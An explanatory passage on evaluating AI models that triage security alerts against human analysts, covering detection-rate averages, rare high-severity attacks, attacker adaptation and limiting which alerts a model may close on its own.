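The standard may even be too strict if analysts can't check every alert. Suppose an analyst recognizes 90% of the attacks she sees but has time for only half of the alerts, chosen at random. She catches 45% of all attacks. A model that recognizes 70% and checks every alert catches 70%, although it is worse than she is at recognizing an attack in any given alert.

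But a company replaces its own analysts, who may be much better than average. Even if they aren't, an average detection rate counts every attack equally, however serious it is. Of the 225 attack-related alerts in the sample used by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website, and only two from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a computer. A model that missed just those two would have a detection rate of 99%. An analyst who caught those two but missed ten of the scanning alerts would have a lower rate but would probably be more useful.

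The average also comes from attacks designed before the model was in use. Once attackers know which model a company relies on, they can look for the cases it gets wrong. A model that beats the average analyst on the day of the test may not do so a year later, so the company would need to keep testing it.

A company can also limit what a model may decide. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the alerts of a large technology company. Models that could close alerts by themselves removed about 90% of the false alarms they received, but also 31–44% of the attacks. The results were much better when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close only some of the rest. A company that works this way should compare the model with its analysts on the alerts the model is allowed to close, since the model's accuracy on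 other alerts doesn't affect the results.
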